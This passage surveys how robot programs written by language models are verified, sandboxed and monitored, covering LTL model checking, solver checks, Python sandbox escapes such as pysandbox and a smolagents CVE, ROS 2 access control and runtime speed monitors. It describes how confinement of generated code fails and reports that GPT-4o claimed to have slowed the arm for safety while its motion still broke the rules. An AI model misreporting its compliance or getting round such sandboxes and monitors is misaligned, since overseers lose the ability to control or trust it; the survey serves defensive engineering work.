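It may seem that a robot with very few commands must have programs that are easy to analyse. Suppose that the toy language gains whole-number variables, arithmetic, conditions and an uncapped `while` loop, and loses every robot command except `place_in`:

```
while n > 1 {
  if even(n) { n = n / 2; }
  else { n = 3 * n + 1; }
}
place_in(c);
```

If the variable starts at 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1, and the robot then places the bottle. Whether the variable reaches 1 from every starting number is the Collatz problem, which mathematicians worked on for decades without finding a proof.

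A language can imitate any computer if it has an uncapped loop and a few whole-number variables that a program can increase, decrease and compare with zero, so Rice's theorem applies to it in full. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) states the theorem for a language called WHILE. The length of the command list doesn't matter, because the theorem applies due to the computation between the commands.

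Two kinds of restriction can make it possible, in principle, to check a program exhaustively. If the language caps every loop, every program stops, and a checker could try every possible run as long as the sensor readings come from a finite range. If the language leaves loops uncapped but lets a program store only a finite set of values, a checker can search the program's states until it finds no new ones.

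| Loops | What a program can store | Can a checker decide every question about behaviour? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | Objects from short lists | Yes | The toy language |
| Capped | Numbers from a finite range | Yes, but perhaps very slowly | The toy language with addition and comparison |
| Uncapped | Answers to yes-or-no questions | Yes | A behaviour tree that repeats forever |
| Uncapped | Numbers of any size | No | The toy language with `while` and arithmetic; general Python |

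A decidable question can still take a long time to answer. Ten nested loops with a cap of 20 each could run their innermost command about 10 trillion times, so the caps in a useful language must be low as well as finite. The answers in the table also assume that each primitive returns after a limited time with one of a limited set of results.

### Turning generated programs into automata

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) applied model checking to robot programs written by GPT-4o-mini. Earlier tools could check Python for errors such as division by zero, but could not check the order of a robot's actions.

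Their method keeps only what matters to such rules. Each sensing function becomes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is in view, and each robot command becomes an event. The software parses the program into an abstract syntax tree and uses built-in conversion rules to turn each part into a piece of a finite automaton. It then combines the automaton with a model of the surroundings in which any set of answers can follow any other. There are 2ⁿ sets of answers to n questions, so ten questions give 1,024.

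The engineers write the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. `G` means always, `F` eventually, `X` at the next step and `U` until. For a wheeled robot driving outdoors, one rule was:

```
G (pedestrian → X ¬ publish velocity)
```

A language model wrote two programs for turning right at an intersection, and a model checker tested them against the rule that whenever the robot observes a pedestrian, its next step must not be a command to move. One program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The model checker found a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrives after the stop, and on the real robot this program did drive with a pedestrian in view. The other program passed the check and drove safely.

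A second example concerns a robot sent to fetch a backpack from a lounge. The robot may ask for help only if both a person and the backpack are in the room. In one generated program, it asks a person to hand over the backpack, and if the answer is no, it asks the next person. In the counterexample, a person takes the backpack away and says no, so the robot breaks the rule by asking somebody else for a backpack that is no longer in the room. Yang and colleagues argue that few engineers would think of testing this case.

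The check finds such cases because its model of the surroundings makes almost no assumptions. The model also allows impossible events, such as a person vanishing between two readings a millisecond apart, so the check will reject some programs unnecessarily.

The exact wording of a rule decides what the check establishes. Suppose that the Python bottle program asked `person_near()`, a yes-or-no question, and consider two versions of the one-metre rule:

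```
G (person near → X ¬ pick)
G ¬ (person near ∧ pick)
```

The program satisfies the first version because it never starts a grasp directly after seeing somebody, but it violates the second because a person can arrive as the grasp begins. If an engineer wrote the first version but meant the second, the proof would be valid but wouldn't establish the property the engineer intended.

The method converts only code structures for which it has a rule, so it works on a restricted part of the language even though the model writes ordinary code. Turning commands into events also discards the numbers, so the rule about pedestrians covers whether the robot moves but not how fast.

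### A theorem about joining verified programs

Long programs have many states, so Yang and colleagues wanted to verify short programs once and join them freely. Their theorem concerns safety properties, which are rules that a run can only break at some definite moment. Once a run has broken such a rule, nothing that happens later can repair it. Let A and B be two automata, and let the joined automaton run A and then step into a starting state of B. The theorem has two assumptions:

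1. A and B each satisfy the safety property.
2. Take any history that has not broken the rule. Adding the last state of A and the first state of B to it must not break the rule either.

It follows that the joined automaton also satisfies the property. Yang and colleagues joined verified manoeuvres such as driving straight, turning and making a U-turn into a longer route, and the robot followed its rules throughout the run they show.

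The second assumption covers only the step where the programs meet. That is enough for rules that relate one step to the next, like the one about pedestrians, but too weak for rules that depend on earlier steps. Suppose that a robot must never touch food after it has touched bleach. Program A puts a bottle of bleach away and returns the arm to its resting position. Program B starts there, looks at the table and picks up an apple. Each program obeys the rule when run alone, and the step from resting to looking never breaks a rule that was unbroken until then. Both assumptions therefore hold, but the joined program breaks the rule. To cover such cases, B would have to pass its check after every history that A can produce, for example with "has touched bleach" added to its starting state.

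Programs that pass verification can also serve as training data. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 100 of them, which raised the probability of satisfying the driving rules by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. Putting one good example in the prompt worked about as well. On other robots and tasks, the trained model improved by 30 percent on average.

### Planning from the rule itself

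A model can also write the rule and leave the plan to other software. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, present Lang2LTL, which translates a navigation command into an LTL formula. "Go to the store, but only after the bank" becomes:

```
F store ∧ (¬ store U bank)
```

Suppose an instruction requires the robot to visit the store, but only after it has visited the bank. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places, a comparison of text embeddings matches them to landmarks on a map, and a small trained model writes the instruction as a formula. A planner then searches the map for a route that satisfies the formula. If there is none, the planner aborts before the robot sets off.

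The test used a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in two indoor environments. Lang2LTL handled 52 commands correctly, of which 12 were impossible, and *Code as Policies* produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the same 52. The choice of 52 favours Lang2LTL, because it leaves out six further commands that Lang2LTL translated wrongly. The researchers' full list of results puts *Code as Policies* at 24 of the 52, one more than their stated total:

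| Commands | Lang2LTL correct | *Code as Policies* acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 40 possible | 40 | 17 |
| 12 impossible | 12 | 7 |
| 6 that Lang2LTL mistranslated | 0 | 2 |
| All 58 | 52 | 26 |

One impossible command was to go to the kitchen table exactly once and also at least twice. No route satisfies the formula for this command, so the planner had nothing to execute, while *Code as Policies* misinterpreted the task. *Code as Policies* stopped correctly on seven of the impossible commands, but its programs never explicitly identified them as impossible.

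The comparison dates from 2023, and current models would probably write much better Python for these commands. Lang2LTL's translator also had extra training on 120,000 combined commands and formulas, whereas *Code as Policies* worked from a prompt. But the planner can detect a contradiction regardless of the model's age. A program that visits the table twice, contradicting its instruction, is still valid Python, because the language does not check programs against instructions.

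The planner guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formula it is given, so a mistranslated command produces a plan that satisfies the wrong formula. In 21 cities that its translator had not seen, Lang2LTL produced the right formula for 81.83% of commands. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, A.R. et al., 2025) has the model generate the formula through code, which ensures correct syntax but cannot ensure the right meaning. The survey by Li and colleagues reports a test in which GPT-4o described planning problems in a formal language. Of its descriptions, 96.1% parsed, but only 24.8% meant what the instruction meant.

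### Solver-checked code on a real arm

In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) let the model keep writing Python and used a solver to check it. In their system, NeSyRo, GPT-4o-mini writes both the program and a specification of the task. The solver, Z3, determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. It checks the program and specification for conflicts, and the model corrects the program until it passes.

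NeSyRo then examines the skill calls in order and gives each one a score:

```
score = plausibility × feasibility
```

A small language model estimates how plausible the call is in the current situation. Feasibility is 1 if a symbolic planner finds that the call's preconditions can be met and 0 otherwise. When the score is too low, the model writes a short exploratory program, for instance to find out whether a drawer is locked. That program goes through the same checks before the robot runs it, and the model then uses the result to revise the original call.

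On a real Franka arm that lacked some of the information it needed, NeSyRo completed 57.5% of tasks, compared with 10.6% for *Code as Policies*. NeSyRo took 7 irreversible actions, compared with 53 for *Code as Policies*.

Most of this gain probably came from looking before acting, since adding a solver to *Code as Policies* without any exploration changed little. The researchers tested that combination only in simulation, using an earlier method called Lemur. These are average success rates across their four types of task, calculated from the published results:

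| Method | Some information missing | All information available |
|---|---|---|
| *Code as Policies* | 23.3% | 72.5% |
| *Code as Policies* with a solver | 25.4% | 78.8% |
| NeSyRo | 62.9% | 86.3% |

The solver added about two points when information was missing and six when it was complete. It can only check the program against a specification, and the same model wrote both, so a misunderstanding of the instruction could appear in both without the solver detecting it. Removing the planner's check on preconditions had a larger effect, lowering NeSyRo's success rate in simulation from 61.9% to 44.3%. That check depended on a description of every skill, which Ahn and colleagues prepared in advance. They name this dependence as a limitation.

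A check can also come before the program is written. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi and L.N., 2026) presents SafeGate, which extracts safety-related properties from the instruction and applies fixed rules to accept or reject it. Accepted instructions then receive conditions for starting, continuing and aborting the task, and the Z3 solver checks these conditions. In tests that included 230 benchmark tasks, SafeGate accepted far fewer defective commands than the comparison methods and still accepted most harmless ones.

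### Proofs and the physical world

The main objection to all these methods is that they only prove things about a model of the world. As Li and colleagues point out, a verified program can still act unsafely when the observed state is wrong or an action has a different effect from the one in the model. For example, if `find` misses a transparent bottle, even a thoroughly checked program will leave it on the table.

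A proof can leave out requirements that the people who wrote it took for granted. For example, a program that never moves the robot satisfies every rule that only forbids actions. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark of programs for industrial controllers in which sabotaged programs that never finish would have satisfied the obvious safety rule for a valve. An engineer therefore has to check for progress as well as safety.

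He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, check both, though for software agents such as airline assistants, not robots. The model writes a plan in a small language of states and transitions, and a program verifier called Dafny examines it before the agent makes any call. The plan must not get stuck, so in every state that isn't an end state, at least one exit must be open. Each tool also has a contract, which consists of a precondition that must hold before the call and a postcondition that the tool promises afterwards. For every call, Dafny has to prove:

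```
facts known at this point ∧ branch condition → precondition of the call
```

In the bottle program, the postcondition of a successful `pick(b)` is that the gripper holds `b`, which is the precondition of `place_in(c)`. The contracts make the proof's assumptions about the world explicit, so software can test them during the run. If a tool's result violates its postcondition, Soteria aborts, because a proof that relied on that contract is no longer valid. On a robot, such a violation could occur when `pick` reports success but a sensor shows that the gripper is empty.

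Soteria broke no rules on 207 tasks, while the other methods complied in at most 93% of cases. It also checks each call during the run and blocks any that would break a rule, so this result doesn't measure the effect of the proofs alone. Some plans ran without a complete proof because the model could not repair them in the allowed number of attempts.

Despite the objection, static checks are useful because they remove a class of errors before anything moves. They can catch a missing `clear` in a rarely used branch, for example, which better cameras would not correct. Static limits can also help with the errors that remain. The toy program makes at most 8 × (2 + 1) = 24 movements, each after its own `clear`. If a `clear` call wrongly succeeds, with somebody within a metre, at most once in 1,000 calls, the chance of this happening during the run is at most 24 × 0.001, or 2.4%. There would be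 no such limit without a cap on the number of movements, and it does not cover people who arrive after the check.

The size of that class of errors depends on the job, and evidence from industrial control suggests that static scores can overstate how well a program works. Li and colleagues describe a test of several code-writing systems on 65 projects for factory controllers. The systems scored within 10 points of each other on a static measure of program structure. When the researchers ran the programs on a live controller and compared their behaviour with that of reference programs, the best system scored 52.2 and the others between 22.4 and 31.4. The controller was not connected to factory equipment, so these lower scores don't measure what the machines would have done.

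Simulation can find some of the errors that static checks miss. In one study of ABB robots that Li and colleagues cite, code that had passed static checks was run in the manufacturer's simulator, which revealed targets out of reach and a suction gripper that released at the wrong height. Engineers can simulate a program in any language, including general Python, but they test only the starting positions and events they try. A simulator also only approximates the real world. ReSkill, another system in the survey, develops programs in a simulated copy of each real task, and its programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials but only 62 of 80 on the real robot.

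## How securely can each design confine a running program?

A program that passes every static check can still misbehave when it runs, and confinement limits the damage it can do. Engineers can confine a program in three ways. They can give the model a language with no construct for reaching files or networks. They can run Python with a filter or a restricted interpreter, inside the same process as other robot software. Or they can run the program in a process or virtual machine isolated from the rest of the computer.

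| Barrier | What engineers have to get right | What one mistake can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Language without the construct | The interpreter and every primitive | Whatever the faulty part can reach |
| Filter or restricted interpreter inside Python | Every route from the permitted code to a forbidden function | Everything the Python process can reach |
| Operating system or virtual machine | The isolating software, and the list of files, devices and connections left open | The host computer, or whatever they left open |

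The barrier must be stronger against deliberate attacks than against accidents. A model's accidental deletion of a file involves no attempt to get around a filter, but somebody who plants a malicious instruction may try hundreds of ways around it and needs only one to work.

### A language without the construct

No word in the toy language opens a file or a network connection. The parser rejects any program that contains an undefined word, so a program written to do either would never start.

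The primitives have no such limit, because they run with all the rights of the robot's software. If engineers add `save_image(name)` and let it write to any file the program names, programs can overwrite the robot's map, even though the grammar has no construct for files. The engineers could prevent this by having the primitive generate the file name. They have to check every primitive for similar problems, which is easier when there are fewer of them.

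A translator needs the same care, because Python will run whatever code the translator produces. If the translator copied a free-text argument into that code without proper quoting, the model could use the argument to run its own Python. The toy grammar avoids this problem because its programs contain only single letters, whole numbers and words from fixed lists.

### The filter in *Code as Policies*

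Liang and colleagues let the model write ordinary Python, so they had to exclude dangerous constructs. Their filter rejected three things:

| Rejected | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| `import` statements | They load further libraries, including those for files and networks |
| Names that begin with two underscores | Python uses them for its internal machinery |
| Calls to `exec` or `eval` | They run text as code, and the filter has not examined that text |

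Python's `exec` function then ran the program with two dictionaries. One held the functions that the program might call. The other started empty and collected the variables and functions that the program defined. For the bottle task, this step might look like this:

```python
available = {"find": find, "pick": pick, "place_in": place_in,
             "person_distance": person_distance, "wait": wait}
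created = {}
exec(code, available, created)
```

The two lines that deleted the robot's map in an earlier example would fail this filter at `import os`. The Python bottle program would pass, and so would this one:

```python
while True:
    pass
```

A program that does nothing and never stops would pass the filter, because none of the three rules covers time or memory. The first dictionary adds functions but doesn't by itself remove the ones built into Python, and any library in it brings along all its own functions. Engineers who rely on such a filter therefore need to know what each of those functions can do. The filter is an easy-to-add guard against accidents in a laboratory where researchers type the instructions themselves, but a poor defence against someone who wants to get past it.

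### The record of Python sandboxes

*Restricted Execution*, a chapter of Python's old documentation, describes two modules, `rexec` and `Bastion`, that let trusted code run untrusted code in a "padded cell". Python's developers disabled both in version 2.3 because of security holes they could not readily fix. According to Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python*, they did not want to give users a false sense of security.

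Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, explained why he was giving up on a later attempt to sandbox Python after three years. The first hole in his sandbox was found three months after its release, and a security challenge in 2013 exposed two more in less than a day. Stinner concluded that the design was wrong because the sandbox was only as secure as the whole core of Python, two directories of which contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Each repair also made the sandbox less useful. Programs could no longer delete an entry from a dictionary, and he judged the sandbox impractical for anything much more complex than simple arithmetic.

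Dower (2018) writes in *PEP 578*, a Python design document, that every past attempt to sandbox CPython, the standard implementation of the language, had failed. The general reason Dower gives is that Python needs the same functions that a sandbox has to remove. For example, Python turns text into executable code whenever it imports a module from source. Removing that ability completely would break imports, but keeping it leaves a program too many indirect ways to reach it. Stinner adds that Python's features for inspecting a running program provide many such routes.

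Python's maintainers have not changed their position since. Dower's document introduced audit hooks, functions that Python calls when a program does something like opening a file. Python's *gh-87604* (2022), a change to the documentation, warns developers not to build a sandbox from these hooks, because malicious code can easily bypass them. Python's *Security policy* doesn't count `exec` running arbitrary code as a vulnerability, since that is its documented purpose. Designers who filter code before passing it to `exec` are therefore responsible for any flaws in that filter. Fedora's *The Python Programming Language*, a guide to defensive coding, also advises against using CPython as a sandbox.

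RestrictedPython's developers, who still maintain it, claim less for their tool. It replaces Python's compiler with one that accepts only a subset of the grammar. Programmers using it can then supply a shortened list of built-in functions and guard access to objects' attributes. The documentation warns that compiling a program this way is not enough, because all library calls remain available until programmers restrict those too, and it recommends protecting the server separately.

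This record concerns attackers, many of them skilled programmers who enjoyed the challenge, so it doesn't show that filters fail to catch a model's ordinary mistakes.

### Interpreters that run only listed constructs

A filter lets Python run everything the filter has not rejected, whereas a restricted interpreter runs only the constructs its developers have implemented. The toy language's interpreter works similarly, with one function for each construct.

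Hugging Face built such an interpreter for smolagents, its library for agents that act by writing Python. According to Hugging Face, the interpreter parses a program into its syntax tree and carries out the tree's operations one by one. The *smolagents documentation* describes it as a first layer of security and warns that no solution is completely safe.

That did not prevent an escape. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in version 1.14.0 that let attackers run arbitrary code on the host. Shortening the list of constructs did not help here, because attackers could escape through modules and functions that the allowlist permitted. GitLab's *Advisory Database* lists the problem as fixed in version 1.17.0.

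Developers of similar tools tend to be open about the limits of their security. The *Security Model* for agex, another Python environment for agents, describes it as a walled garden rather than a fortress. Its developers want to stop an agent from accidentally deleting files, and they concede that a virtual machine is more secure in theory.

### STELP

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, combine a filter with a restricted interpreter. They developed the system at the bank Capital One for software agents, and have not tested it on robots. It works in four steps:

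1. STELP parses the generated program into a syntax tree.
2. It compares the tree with a "safe grammar", the part of Python that the engineers have chosen to allow for this use. They can also limit how deeply loops may nest.
3. It transpiles the program, which means translating it into other source code. The new code does the same work but passes each operation through a function that enforces the engineers' settings, such as which tools the program may call and how long each call may take.
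4. It runs the new code statement by statement. If something goes wrong, a second language model turns the error into advice for the model that wrote the program.

To test this, Shinde and colleagues started with 164 harmless Python programs from a standard benchmark. They had a Llama model insert 12 kinds of weakness into them, which left 470 unsafe programs after people removed faulty samples. They compared STELP with CodeShield, a tool from Meta that searches code for suspicious patterns.

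| Tool | Unsafe programs blocked | Safe programs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| STELP | 100% | 98.1% |
| CodeShield | 68% | 93% |

STELP's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Shinde and colleagues chose the smallest set of permissions that let the benchmark's safe programs run, then tuned it slightly. STELP blocked most of the unsafe programs because they called a function or imported a package outside that set. A robot's programs would vary more and need wider permissions, which would leave more room for harm. Some of the weaknesses tested are also mild, such as writing to the eleventh place in a list of five, which raises an error in ordinary Python anyway.

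The number of samples also limits the conclusion. Even if the 470 programs were a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. But attackers don't choose at random, and these programs came from a model instructed to insert a known weakness, not to defeat STELP.

STELP added little delay in a test of 262 programs, with a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93. The longest delay was 520 milliseconds, which might matter inside a fast control loop but not before a grasp that takes several seconds.

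A robot would expose two problems that matter less in software. STELP can discover a forbidden call only when execution reaches it. Suppose that `send_report` is not on the list in this program:

```python
pick(bottle)
send_report(bottle)
place_in(crate)
```

STELP would stop at the second line, when the bottle is already in the gripper. A software agent can often discard unfinished work, but a robot needs a safe way to put the bottle down. Checking the whole program for unlisted names before the robot moves would catch this case.

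Automatic retries are the other problem. STELP repeats a tool call that has failed or timed out, waiting longer before each attempt. This is harmless for a search query, but a call that moves the arm forward by 10 cm may time out after the arm has moved, and the retry would move it another 10 cm. Engineers would have to switch retries off for such primitives, or define them by their target position so that a repeated call changes nothing.

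### Python syntax without CPython

Pydantic's *Monty* describes an interpreter that applies the toy language's principle to a subset of Python. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, programs in Monty can access the host only through the host functions and folders that engineers choose to connect, because the interpreter implements no other operation that would allow it. On a robot, the host functions would be the primitives.

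According to the technical page for the Monty package, the interpreter is written in Rust and uses no part of CPython. Confinement therefore no longer depends on the huge code base that caused pysandbox to fail. But without CPython, programs cannot load libraries written in C, such as NumPy and SciPy. The elevator program described earlier, which fitted a plane to a wall with SciPy, would not run unless engineers supplied the fitting routine as a host function. They would then have to trust that function as they trust any other primitive.

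Monty is also new, and its developers label it experimental. Pydantic invited people to attack it, and *Hack Monty* reports that the challenge revealed a vulnerability in the sandbox. The company now runs a permanent bounty programme for such vulnerabilities.

Pydantic promotes Monty mainly for its speed. In the company's own tests, a new Monty sandbox was ready in 0.80 milliseconds, compared with 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container, a common way of isolating software. The comparison favours Monty because its workers were already running, while the containers had to start from scratch. The difference hardly matters for a robot, since starting a new container for each of 300 short programs would add only about a minute in total.

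A more useful feature for robots is that Monty can save a program's entire state when the program calls a host function. The harness could pause the bottle program at `pick`, wait for a person's approval and continue an hour later. By then somebody may have moved the bottle, so `pick` would have to check its position again.

### Isolation by the operating system

After giving up on pysandbox, Stinner recommended putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox. The operating system then blocks forbidden requests whatever language the program uses. Linux's seccomp mechanism limits which requests a process can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container gives the process its own view of files and, usually, of the network. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the program never makes requests directly to the host's kernel.

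This approach suits general Python because the barrier surrounds NumPy, SciPy and any code the model writes. The worker process in *HexaShell* works this way. However, engineers have to configure the barrier correctly, because a program whose container has access to the arm controller's USB port can drive the arm directly, bypassing every check in the robot's software.

The isolating software can also have flaws, so engineers sometimes put one barrier inside another. In *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) describes a working "sandbox-in-a-sandbox" that runs Monty inside WebAssembly, a format for running programs in isolation, originally in web browsers. Pydantic's commercial version adds isolation by the operating system and can run on a different computer from the application, which limits the damage if a program escapes. A second barrier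 helps most when it shares little code with the first, because one flaw is then unlikely to let a program through both.

### The robot's own network

A robot program can cause damage over a local network without contacting the internet. In ROS 2, the current version of ROS, programs on the same local network find each other automatically and exchange messages on named channels called topics. By default, any program on that network can publish on any topic. An arm controller that takes joint positions from a topic will act on those sent by a generated program just as it would on those from the motion planner.

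An allowlist may name only `find` and `pick` even though the process running the program can command every motor. A container doesn't necessarily prevent this, because engineers often let it share the host's network so that the ROS 2 programs inside can find the robot. The container then protects the robot's files, but a program inside it can still command the actuators.

Engineers can set up access control in ROS 2 with the SROS2 tools. Each program receives a key, a signed certificate and a signed list of the topics it may publish to or listen to. Security is off by default, so engineers have to switch it on for the controllers as well as the generated program. A controller with the usual secure settings ignores programs without a valid certificate. The generated program must also be unable to read the other programs' keys, or it could impersonate the motion planner.

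The alternative is to keep the generated program off the ROS 2 network. The program sends each call over a single connection to a host process, which checks the call and then passes it to the robot. *HexaShell* uses such a host process. Engineers then have only one connection to guard and can put all their checks in the host process. A coding agent with a terminal on the robot's own computer, as in OpenRUA, has no host process between it and the robot, so engineers have to put the limits on the topics or in the controllers.

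Access control also works by name, so a program allowed to publish on the wheel-speed topic can send any speed, including one that is dangerous in a crowded corridor.

### Primitives that accept text or code

A restricted language can lose its security if one of its primitives runs general Python. In *Code as Policies*, the function `parse_obj` takes a phrase such as "the left most block" and has the model write a new Python program to work out which object the phrase refers to. Liang and colleagues applied their filter to generated programs in general, so this second program was as restricted as the first.

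If `parse_obj` were added to the toy language, the bottle program would still parse, and its text would still determine its limit on grasps. But each call to `parse_obj` would run a new Python program, with loops, arithmetic and whatever functions were in scope. If the phrase passed to `parse_obj` came from text that a camera had read, whoever wrote that text would influence the new program.

Free text is less risky when software treats it only as data. For example, an interpreter could accept only "yes", "no" or the name of a detected object as an answer from TypeFly's `probe`. The answer could then affect which branch the program takes but could not add commands. For every primitive that accepts text, engineers have to find out whether any later component runs the text as code or follows it as an instruction.

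### Stopping a runaway program

Liang and colleagues give this example of a generated loop, which moves a robot sideways until it sees an apple:

```python
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

If there is no apple, the loop never ends. Assuming the speed is in metres per second, a 60-second time limit would end the program after the robot had travelled 6 metres.

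Ending the program may not stop the robot. Some controllers hold the last speed they received until another command arrives. A navigation server may keep driving the robot to a destination after the program that requested it has ended. The time limit therefore has to trigger a stop command from outside the program. Engineers can also set the controller to stop the robot if it receives no new command for, say, half a second.

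Programs also need a memory limit, because one that saves every camera image in a growing list can exhaust the computer's memory. If the arm's controller runs on the same computer, its updates may then arrive late. Stinner found that running untrusted code in a separate process made time and memory limits easier to enforce. Monty's interpreter enforces such limits itself and refuses an oversized request before allocating any memory for it. The toy language caps its loops and has no lists that can grow, but a call to `find` could still hang, so each primitive needs its own time limit.

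### The channel that has to stay open

All three barriers have to let the program move the robot, so a well-confined program can still cause harm. If a bottle of drain cleaner stands among the water bottles on the table and `find` returns it with the others, the program will put it in the crate with the drinking water. It will have opened no file, contacted no other computer and called only permitted primitives. The arm could also knock over equipment within its reach, including the computer that runs the sandbox.

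Engineers can limit the movements a program can command by offering `place_in` instead of direct control of the joints. The program can still do harm with the remaining movements, so preventing that harm requires rules on movement that are enforced outside the program.

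## How hard is it to write rules for what the robot may do?

A rule is easy to write if it concerns a command's name or arguments, such as a speed. It is harder if it depends on what is happening around the robot, and hardest if it depends on the combined effect of a series of actions. The choice between Python and a restricted language affects how early software can enforce a rule. The choice of primitives matters more because it determines which rules engineers can write.

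### One speed limit in three places

A made-up rule might forbid the arm from moving faster than 0.25 m/s while a person is within one metre. In this example, `pick` and `place_in` now take a speed as an extra argument, the arm can reach 1 m/s, and `person_distance` measures from the arm's base.

The designer of the toy language could put the rule in the command table by allowing only speeds from 1 to 25 centimetres per second. The parser would then reject `pick(b, 80)`. But the parser has no information about people, so the arm would be limited to a quarter of its top speed even in an empty room.

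A static check could allow faster movements if the program tests the distance directly before each one. The test needs a margin, because a person can approach while the arm is moving:

```
distance at the start ≥ 1 m + person's top speed × longest movement
```

If people move at up to 2 m/s and `pick` can take 12 seconds, as assumed earlier, the margin is 24 metres. The arm could move fast only if nobody were within 25 metres when it started. A lower-level command that moves the arm for at most 1.5 seconds would reduce that distance to 4 metres, which is practical in a large workshop but not in a kitchen.

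A run-time monitor can keep measuring during the movement. In this version, the engineers put it inside the primitive:

```python
def pick(thing, speed):
    arm.set_limit(min(speed, 0.25))
    motion = start_pick(thing)
    while motion.running():
        near = person_distance() < 1.5
        arm.set_limit(min(speed, 0.25) if near else speed)
        sleep(0.01)
    return motion.succeeded()
```

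The code uses 1.5 metres because the arm cannot slow down instantly. If the cameras take 0.1 seconds to register a person and the arm takes 0.15 seconds to slow from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s, a person moving at 2 m/s covers half a metre in those 0.25 seconds. A monitor that measured the distance only at the start of each call would need the same 25 metres as the static check.

| Where the engineers put the rule | What it enforces | What it costs |
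|---|---|---|
| Range of the speed argument | The arm never exceeds 0.25 m/s | Slow work in an empty room |
| Static check | `pick` runs fast only if nobody is within 25 metres at the start | Almost no fast movements indoors |
| Monitor during each call | The arm slows when a person comes within 1.5 metres | Constant, reliable measurement of the distance |

The monitor doesn't examine the program, so it works equally well for Python and the toy language. The program must be confined so that it cannot bypass the monitor. The monitor also needs a rule for missing data. If the cameras stop sending images, it should assume that a person is near.

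The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes two alternatives to slowing the arm. Some monitors block a plan if the robot's predicted motion would leave a set of states known to be safe. Others change the control command only as much as needed to keep it within the limits.

### What a restricted language adds

The monitor can act late on the speed rule without harm, because the arm can slow down and carry on. This doesn't work for some other rules. Suppose the crate may hold at most eight bottles and a program tries to add a ninth. The monitor can refuse `place_in`, but by then the robot is holding a bottle it has nowhere to put. In the toy language, a checker can reject `max 9` before the arm moves and tell the model which line to change.

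Some rules also concern the whole program. "Put down everything you pick up" is an example:

```
G (holding → F ¬ holding)
```

A monitor can report that the program has broken this rule only when the program ends with the object still in the gripper, because until then the program might still put it down. A static check on a toy program can follow every path to its end and find one that leaves the bottle in the gripper. The same check is possible for some Python programs, but not for Python in general.

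Engineers can reject some faulty Python programs early by running them in a simulator and checking which robot functions they call. RoboEval, a 2023 benchmark for service robots, used this method with its eight robot functions. Its simulator tracks rooms, objects and people's answers but doesn't model physics. It runs each program from several starting states and lists the robot calls in order. In one task, the robot has to ask Alice, in her office, whether she would like to have lunch and, if so, tell her to meet the user in the lobby. When the simulated Alice says yes, the list must show the robot going to her office, asking her and giving her the message, in that order. If she says no, the list must include the question but no message after it.

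*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* uses a separate rule for each starting state. A single formula in LTL, the temporal logic introduced earlier, can cover both of Alice's answers, but the researchers found such formulas tedious to write and easy to get wrong. Splitting the rule made each part short enough to read quickly. However, the rules cover only the starting states that somebody has set up, so a program that fails when Alice is out of the office would pass unless one of those states has an empty office.

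### The command a rule attaches to

"Do not cut anything but food" is a short rule in English, and it is just as short in code if the robot has a primitive called `cut`:

```python
if kind_of(thing) not in FOOD:
    refuse()
```

Now suppose the only motion primitive is `move(x, y, z, speed)`. Cutting is then a series of movements with a knife in the gripper, and the monitor receives only coordinates and speeds. To enforce the rule, it would have to recognise cutting from the path of the blade and work out what is under it.

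| Rule | With `move(x, y, z, speed)` | With `cut(thing)` |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below 0.25 m/s near people | Compare the speed argument with the limit | The call contains no speed, so the limit has to go inside the primitive |
| Keep the gripper out of a fixed zone | Check the target and the path | The call contains no coordinates, so the check has to go inside the primitive |
| Cut only food | Recognise cutting from the movements | Compare the object with a list |

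Engineers who want to enforce all three rules therefore need checks at two levels. The speed and zone checks belong close to the motors, and the food check belongs at a level where actions and objects still have names.

RoboCritics is a system of checks at the lower level. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, had GPT-4o write programs for a small industrial arm, using commands such as `move_to` and `reduce_speed`. Before the real arm moves, the software simulates the motion and five "critics" examine it for collisions, excessive speed, dangerous gripper angles, places where the arm could trap a hand, and use of too much space. The speed critic calculates the speed of each part of the arm:

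```
speed = distance between two successive positions / time between them
```

This can catch an elbow that swings faster than the gripper, which a check on the speed argument would miss. The critic gives a warning above a recommended speed and an error above the robot's maximum. It doesn't account for people, and the simulated scene is static, so it could enforce the 0.25 m/s limit but couldn't check whether a person is near.

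Kim and colleagues tried putting the rules in the prompt instead. Over three tasks, programs written that way averaged 6.3 out of 10 on a score based on the critics, compared with 7.7 when the critics examined the motion and the model revised its program. The model often wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety, but the resulting motion still broke the rules. Revising with the critics' feedback took more attempts, five per task compared with an average of 2.3.

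Eighteen people then used the same programming system, either with or without the critics. Those with the critics scored 6.78 on the easiest task and 6.67 on the second, compared with 5.56 and 5.44 for the others. On the hardest task they scored 5.56, compared with 3.89, but that difference was not statistically significant. The critics also produced the scores, so the study shows that people could fix the problems the critics reported, but not whether the programs were safer in other respects.

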